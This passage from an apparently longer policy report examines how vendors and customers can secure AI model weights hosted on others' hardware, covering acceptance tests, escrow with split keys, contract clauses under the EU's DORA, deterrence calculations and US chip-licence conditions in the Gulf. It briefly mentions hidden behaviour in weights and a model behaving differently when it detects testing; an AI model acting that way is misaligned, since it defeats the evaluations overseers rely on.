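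The scan also requires access to the model's internals, which the customer can't get when the model runs on protected hardware. An auditor both sides trust could run the scan before the vendor encrypts the weights, and publish a hash so the customer can confirm it received the same file.

### Frozen versions, approved updates and acceptance tests

A customer can freeze its model by recording a hash of the weights and refusing any file that doesn't match, so the vendor can't change the model's behaviour by replacing the weights. This addresses Michael's worry that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, but it also preserves any hidden behaviour already in the model.

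The program that runs the weights may have security holes, so the customer should keep patching it, which doesn't require changing the model. The model also becomes less secure with age, because attackers keep finding new prompts that manipulate it and the vendor can no longer train it to resist them.

With customer-approved updates, the customer's staff test each new version before it is installed. Claude Gov works this way. The customer should keep the previous version ready, which is easy because even a large model fits on a pocket-sized drive. The vendor may object if the old version's software has a flaw that could let someone steal the weights. Running the old weights with the patched software avoids this dispute.

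Acceptance tests are good at finding open refusals. Suppose the department gives a new version *n* prompts that represent its real work, and the version refuses none. With 95% confidence, the true refusal rate *r* on such work is then at most about

*r* = 3 / *n*

With 10,000 prompts, *r* is at most 0.03%. The department can write these prompts itself and keep them secret, so the vendor can't train the model to pass them. Such a test would probably have caught the CDC's problem before its scientists did. It can't measure how the model handles tasks that the customer left out, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

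These measures protect the customer against bad updates, but they don't help if the vendor stops supplying new versions. The customer would then be left with a model that is approved and well tested but increasingly out of date.

### A second supplier

A customer with a second supplier can leave the first. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from, which made the threat to exclude the company believable. A second supplier helps the customer less if both suppliers could fail for the same reason.

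If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of cutting the customer off in a given year, the chance of losing both is

0.05² = 0.25%

Now suppose the customer is European, both suppliers are American, and four of those five percentage points come from the chance that the US government orders all American vendors to stop. The chance of losing both is then about 4%, sixteen times as high. The customer would do better with one American supplier and either a European one or an openly published model run on its own machines. It would still need to check a published model for hidden behaviour, but it could inspect the weights.

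Henderson's warning suggests another shared cause. A government that excludes one vendor over its usage limits will probably expect the next vendor to accept the government's terms, so the remaining vendors may all offer the same conditions. That suits the government but not a customer who wanted a vendor that keeps its usage limits.

A customer that has signed a contract with a second supplier still needs time to switch. Trade associations told Lin that contractors had to re-engineer their products to remove Claude, and another model may need different prompts, tools and tests. The customer can shorten the switch by sending a small share of its real work, say 5%, to the second supplier all year round. Its staff then learn which tasks the second model does badly before they have to rely on it.

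### Escrow of weights

In escrow, the vendor deposits its weights with an independent agent, who gives them to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or an order to stop serving the customer. In April 2025, a few weeks before the report about Khan, Microsoft similarly promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required Microsoft to suspend services in Europe.

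The deposit has to include the model's weights, the program that runs the model, and the instructions for building that program. The customer also needs enough accelerators to run the model and staff who know how to do it. Otherwise, a ministry that has always used the vendor's servers could receive the weights during a crisis and have no way to run them. The escrow agent should test the deposit in advance by running the deposited copy and comparing its hash with that of the model in service.

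For the vendor, an escrow deposit is another copy that someone might steal. It can reduce the danger by encrypting the deposit and splitting the key *k* into two parts:

*k* = *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂

The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR. The vendor chooses *k*₁ at random, calculates *k*₂ from *k*₁ and the key, and gives one part to the agent and the other to the customer. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key. The customer and the agent could still combine them before the agreed event, so the vendor has to trust the agent to wait.

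The agent's location matters as much as its honesty. A US order that stops an American vendor would probably also stop an American agent. If the agent were in Switzerland, the US government would have to pressure another government or the agent itself, and the vendor might face penalties at home for arranging the release.

A vendor that fears misuse has a further reason to reject escrow, because a customer with the key can train the model to stop refusing requests. Escrow would have given the department a Claude without Anthropic's limits, so a vendor in Anthropic's position could agree to it only if a dispute over those limits were not grounds for release.

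## What can contracts and licence conditions secure?

A contract can require a host to keep evidence, give warning and pay for damage, but it can't stop the host from copying a file. Whether it deters theft depends on how likely the vendor is to find out and how the penalty compares with the gain. Governments can also attach conditions to licences for the chips a model runs on. The United States has done this for companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but it has not published the security terms.

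### The clauses and the evidence they need

| Clause | Threat it answers | Evidence needed to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The host distils the model, removes its safeguards or uses it for a forbidden purpose | Usage logs, or a fingerprint in the suspected copy |
| Security standard | An intruder or a dishonest administrator copies the weights | Attestation reports, patch records and results of test attacks |
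| Access and audit | One party hides a violation | Inspection of machines and records |
| Subcontractors | A company that nobody has vetted handles weights, data or credentials | A current list of subcontractors and logs of their access |
| Breach notice | An intruder moves from one party to the other before anyone gives warning | A dated record of the first suspicion |
| Forensic cooperation | Neither party can work out what happened | Preserved logs, disk copies and model versions |
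| Suspension | The damage continues while the parties argue | A record of the event that allows suspension |
| Return or destruction of weights | The host keeps a copy after the contract ends | An inventory of copies and backups, and proof that the key no longer exists |
| Exit help | The customer suddenly loses a system it depends on | A transition plan that both sides have tested |
| Liability | A violation costs less than it gains | Proof of the breach, its cause and the loss |

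Few contracts for closed models on a customer's premises are public. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2, which users download and run on their own machines, contains two of these clauses. It forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", which covers distillation. If Meta ends the agreement, the user has to "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". But Meta can't see a user's machines, so to learn of a breach it would have to recognise its model in a rival's product or hear from an informant.

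A permitted-use clause can matter even when the vendor can't monitor compliance, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over "any lawful use" showed, but a security clause is much weaker unless compliance can be measured. If the host promises only reasonable security, the parties can argue for years about whether an unpatched server was reasonable. A clause that lists the approved firmware versions and allows 14 days to install a patch leaves less to argue about, and an attestation report can show whether the host has complied.

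An audit right is useful only if it lets auditors inspect enough to find a violation. Suppose a host keeps an illicit copy of the model on one of its 40 servers and an auditor examines ten chosen at random. The auditor has a 25% chance of finding the copy, or almost none if the host knows the date and moves it to a drive beforehand. Unannounced visits would work better, but a hospital or an army will probably resist them.

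Breach notification laws may not require a partner to tell a vendor that its model has been stolen. These laws generally apply when someone obtains personal information, such as Social Security numbers, according to *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a Legal 500 article for company lawyers. The contract therefore has to require the partner to warn the vendor. The deadline should run from the first suspicion, because a full account can take much longer, as it did at Fireworks.

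AI contracts may also omit forensic cooperation, according to the same article. Without a clause requiring it, a customer whose model starts giving corrupted answers can't demand the vendor's training records, and a vendor whose model turns up in a rival's product can't demand the host's logs. The clause should also set how long both sides keep their records. Poisoned training data may go unnoticed for months, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could have no relevant records left.

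When a contract ends, the host can certify that it has deleted every copy of the weights, but the vendor can't inspect a copy it doesn't know about. If the weights were delivered encrypted, the vendor can destroy its own copy of the key and any copy held in escrow. Any remaining encrypted copy of the weights is then useless unless someone has already extracted the key or the decrypted weights.

### Article 30 as a model for banks

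Small customers usually have to accept a large vendor's terms. Financial companies in the EU have more bargaining power because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain clauses in their technology contracts. A bank can tell a vendor that it isn't allowed to sign without these clauses. The law covers banks, insurers and investment firms, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

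Article 30 lists the required clauses. It also requires one contract in which both sides' rights and obligations are "clearly allocated and set out in writing" (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, 2022). The Dutch financial regulator, AFM, explains that some clauses apply to every technology contract. Contracts for services that support a critical or important function need additional clauses.

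Every contract has to describe the service and state whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of it. It also has to:

- name the countries where the supplier provides the service and stores data;
- let the bank recover its data if the supplier fails or the contract ends;
- require the supplier to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand;
- set out termination rights and notice periods.

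For critical functions, the supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect its service, maintain and test contingency plans, and take part in simulated attacks. Bastion's *DORA Contractual Requirements*, a guide from a compliance vendor, lists unrestricted access, inspection and audit among the mandatory rights. If an inspection would affect other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.

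The supplier of a critical function must also keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. AFM says the bank's exit strategy must consider disruption, declining quality and early termination. A bank whose AI vendor stopped supplying new versions could face all three.

A supplementary EU standard, published online by Grace GRC, covers the chains of subcontractors behind many financial services. The second Fireworks intrusion came through such a chain. A bank needs to know about these subcontractors before an incident, because it may have no contract with them and no right to their logs.

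Article 30 is a good template for protecting a customer, but its duties fall on the supplier, and it doesn't require the bank to protect the supplier's weights. A vendor that installs a secret model in the bank's building would have to add duties for the bank, including a duty to warn the vendor if the bank suspects that someone has copied the model.

The bank's inspection rights may also conflict with a sealed virtual machine that its staff can't examine. The bank and the supplier should agree in the contract who may audit the software, and they should do so before installation, while the bank can still choose another supplier.

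### When would a penalty deter theft?

Suppose a host could gain *G* = $100 million by stealing a model. The contract caps its liability at *P* = $5 million, and the vendor has a *d* = 30% chance of detecting the theft. If the vendor can prove every theft it detects, the expected penalty is

*dP* = 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million

The host would expect a net gain of $98.5 million. Better detection would hardly change this, because even a host certain to be caught would lose only $5 million.

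The host may also lose future business. If *B* is the profit it expects from continuing to work with the vendor, the theft is unprofitable when

*d*(*P* + *B*) > *G*

The table assumes that a court would award $100 million without the cap and that future business is worth either nothing or $200 million to the host.

| Contract and circumstances | Chance of detection | Damages | Lost business | Expected penalty |
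|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability | 30% | $5 million | None | $1.5 million |
| Capped, with better detection | 90% | $5 million | None | $4.5 million |
| Uncapped liability | 30% | $100 million | None | $30 million |
| Uncapped, with better detection | 90% | $100 million | None | $90 million |
| Capped, with business to lose | 30% | $5 million | $200 million | $61.5 million |
| Uncapped, with business to lose | 30% | $100 million | $200 million | $90 million |
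| Uncapped, with business to lose and better detection | 60% | $100 million | $200 million | $180 million |

Only the last combination deters the theft. At a 30% chance of detection, uncapped damages alone would have to exceed $333 million to deter it, and courts usually award compensation for a loss, not a multiple of it. With $200 million of business also at stake, the vendor needs to raise the chance of detection only slightly above one in three.

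Damages also require proof. The Legal 500 article notes that model weights may qualify as trade secrets, but a vendor suing over an imitation has to show that the imitation derives substantially from the original. If the vendor could prove only half the thefts it detected, the uncapped $30 million would fall to $15 million.

A vendor can stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a news aggregator page, reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025, and that the US government blacklisted the company in November 2026 over the alleged diversion of chips to China. If the report is right, Nvidia acted about 17 months before the government.

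A cap may not protect a deliberate thief anyway. German law, for example, doesn't let a party exclude liability for its own intentional acts in advance. Caps matter more when the host is careless. Suppose a $2 million security upgrade would reduce the chance of an outsider stealing the $100 million model from 10% to 2%. With the cap, the host saves

(0.10 − 0.02) × $5 million = $400,000

in expected liability, so the upgrade isn't worth the price. Without a cap it saves $8 million, assuming that the host would have to pay whenever a theft occurred. A small testing firm couldn't pay $100 million, though, so the vendor would also need to require insurance.

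These calculations treat the host as a single decision-maker, but a technician who sells a copy for $1 million leaves the host to pay the damages. Liability still gives the host a reason to watch its technicians, but criminal law and personal consequences matter more to the technician.

### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

A government can cut off a host's supply of chips, which is a larger threat to the host's future business than most vendors can make. In November 2025, the United States authorised both G42 in the UAE and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each.

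The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't list them. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, 2026) called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish standards for physical security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries.

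An earlier licence, for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE, restricted entry by personnel from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). That would keep some unwanted visitors out, but it wouldn't restrict an Emirati technician or police officer.

The US government has been more open about its conditions for chip sales to China. The licence conditions, published in the Federal Register, require the final recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. They also limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped for use in the United States. These conditions show that a government can publish the duties it imposes, even though it may have good reason to keep the layout of a guarded site secret.

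In July 2026, the United States removed the licence requirement for advanced chips going to some buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) covers G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The rule sets no terms for protecting model weights. The government would normally write security conditions into a licence, and the rule leaves unclear whether the conditions of November 2025 apply to chips that arrive without one.

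The permission for G42 and Core42 will "automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. If they haven't become US companies by then, they have to apply to keep the permission. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts said they had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether incorporation in a US state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake.

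June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the permission without restructuring the companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). The deadline gives Washington leverage over who owns G42. A change of ownership wouldn't by itself make the server rooms harder to enter, though the new owner might be easier to sue.

Saudi buyers still depend on US export approvals. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia in October 2026 by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. If that customer is an AI developer, its model weights could be stored in a building whose security conditions only Humain and the US government know.

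Another US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, and the threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

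The November rule also removed a Biden-era export control on the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. A vendor that sends weights to Abu Dhabi therefore has to rely mainly on its own contract and technical protections. The rule on chips can still help by controlling who rents computing power in the same building, but it doesn't require the host to leave the vendor's model alone.

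### The proposal for standard Gulf agreements

In *Silicon Statecraft*, Kody McKinley, a US Army special operations veteran, proposed a standard agreement for American-backed data centres in the Gulf. The main terms would work as follows:

1. The vendor's weights stay in hardware-protected areas, with independent attestation. The system logs every access, and US auditors can read the logs.
2. Chips report where they are, who is running them and whether their workloads cross agreed limits.
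3. If a restricted company, person or country gains access, the contract automatically reduces the host's computing quota and switches off sensitive features.
4. The host gets them back after someone has verified the repair.

This automatic penalty is called a snapback. Suppose G42 let a blacklisted contractor maintain one of its server halls. Once this appeared in the access records, G42's computing quota might fall by 40% until auditors confirmed that the contractor had gone. McKinley doesn't specify a percentage. A partial cut would let hospitals and other essential users keep working.

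The snapback addresses a problem that the earlier calculation left out. Even after detecting a violation, the injured party may decide not to punish it. If *e* is the chance that it does, the expected penalty becomes

*de*(*P* + *B*)

In the last case in the table, a government that punished only half the violations it detected would reduce the expected penalty from $180 million to $90 million, and theft would again be profitable. Washington has reasons to be lenient with the UAE. The July rule praises the country's role in Operation Epic Fury. An automatic penalty would bring *e* closer to 1, because officials would have to act to stop it rather than agree to impose it.

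*U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) proposes a more gradual approach in which the host's current compliance determines how many chips it receives later. Washington would judge compliance partly by how often and when chips go missing, and would formally include location trackers in the arrangement. This suits a buyer that expects many more shipments. It is less useful for protecting weights, because a host can copy a model without moving any chips.

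*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) also supported data centres in the Gulf, provided they had safeguards, and noted that the security measures were still being developed. McKinley's proposal is more concrete, but it depends on the hardware protections that researchers with physical access have broken. If a host forged its attestation reports, the automatic penalty would not start.

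Workload tracking could also expose confidential work by Emirati ministries to American auditors. The host might agree to report the quantity and type of computing but refuse to share prompts. Those reports would help auditors find a large unauthorised training run, but probably not a distillation campaign that looks like ordinary use.

The contract would also need to distinguish a breach from a technical failure. When Iranian drones cut the power to Amazon's data centres, the machines there could not have sent reports. An automatic penalty for missing reports would have punished the host for being attacked, but an exception for emergencies would give a dishonest host an excuse to disconnect the monitor.

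### When a contract is hard to enforce

A host state can order a local company to break its contract, and local courts may excuse the company for obeying. The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses for sending personal data abroad offer useful wording for this situation. They require the recipient to tell the sender promptly about a government's demand, "to review the legality of the request for disclosure", and to challenge the demand if it finds reasonable grounds. A vendor could ask the company hosting its model weights to make the same promises about them.

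These promises give the vendor time to disable a key or call its own government, if the warning arrives. If local law forbids a warning, the Commission's clauses require the recipient to seek a waiver, but the government can refuse. If soldiers arrive without a written demand, the recipient has nothing to challenge.

A vendor can improve its position by choosing arbitration outside the host state. It could then try to collect an award from the host's property elsewhere. Core42, for example, is expanding a computing site in New York to 60 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM. A vendor with a valid award against Core42 might be able to recover money through American courts. Collecting from a foreign government would be much harder, because it can claim immunity for much of its property.

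Suspension can also hurt the party that uses it. A vendor that earns $40 million a year from a host would lose $10 million by suspending the service for three months, twice what it could recover under the capped contract. A customer that suspends may lose a system its staff need every day. McKinley similarly warns that the United States would lose influence in the Gulf if abuses there led Congress to cut off access.

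The parties can make suspension less disruptive by taking smaller steps. A vendor could withhold new versions while leaving the installed model running, and a customer could remove an agent's permission to change files while still letting it read them. The contract should list these steps and what triggers them, since a party that suspends without a valid reason may be in breach.

A hidden violation is harder to deal with, because none of these steps begins until someone suspects it. Under the November chip rule, an exporter has to assume that it needs a licence if a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers. A vendor's contract could similarly treat missing logs as a breach unless the host had a good explanation. This wouldn't expose a host that falsified its logs well, but it would stop a host from gaining by deleting them.

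### How clauses support technical checks

Contracts are useful despite their limits, because many failures involve careless staff or slow decisions rather than a determined thief or a hostile state. A clause can specify who must act and by when. For example, a host's technician who finds an unknown login at 2 a.m. shouldn't have to wait for both companies' lawyers to decide whether to call the vendor.

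Technical checks also need supporting contract terms. Suppose the key service withholds the key after the host changes its firmware, and the host complains that it has paid for a model it can't use. If the contract requires approved firmware, the vendor can refuse the key without breaching the contract, and the host has to restore the old version or submit the new one for review. Without that clause, the vendor might have to choose between releasing its weights to an unapproved machine and paying damages for the outage.

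The same applies to an egress limit, which a host can bypass in its own building. A contract can allow the vendor to seal the connections, inspect them and end the agreement if a seal is broken. The vendor would have to prove only that someone had broken the seal, not that the host had stolen the weights.
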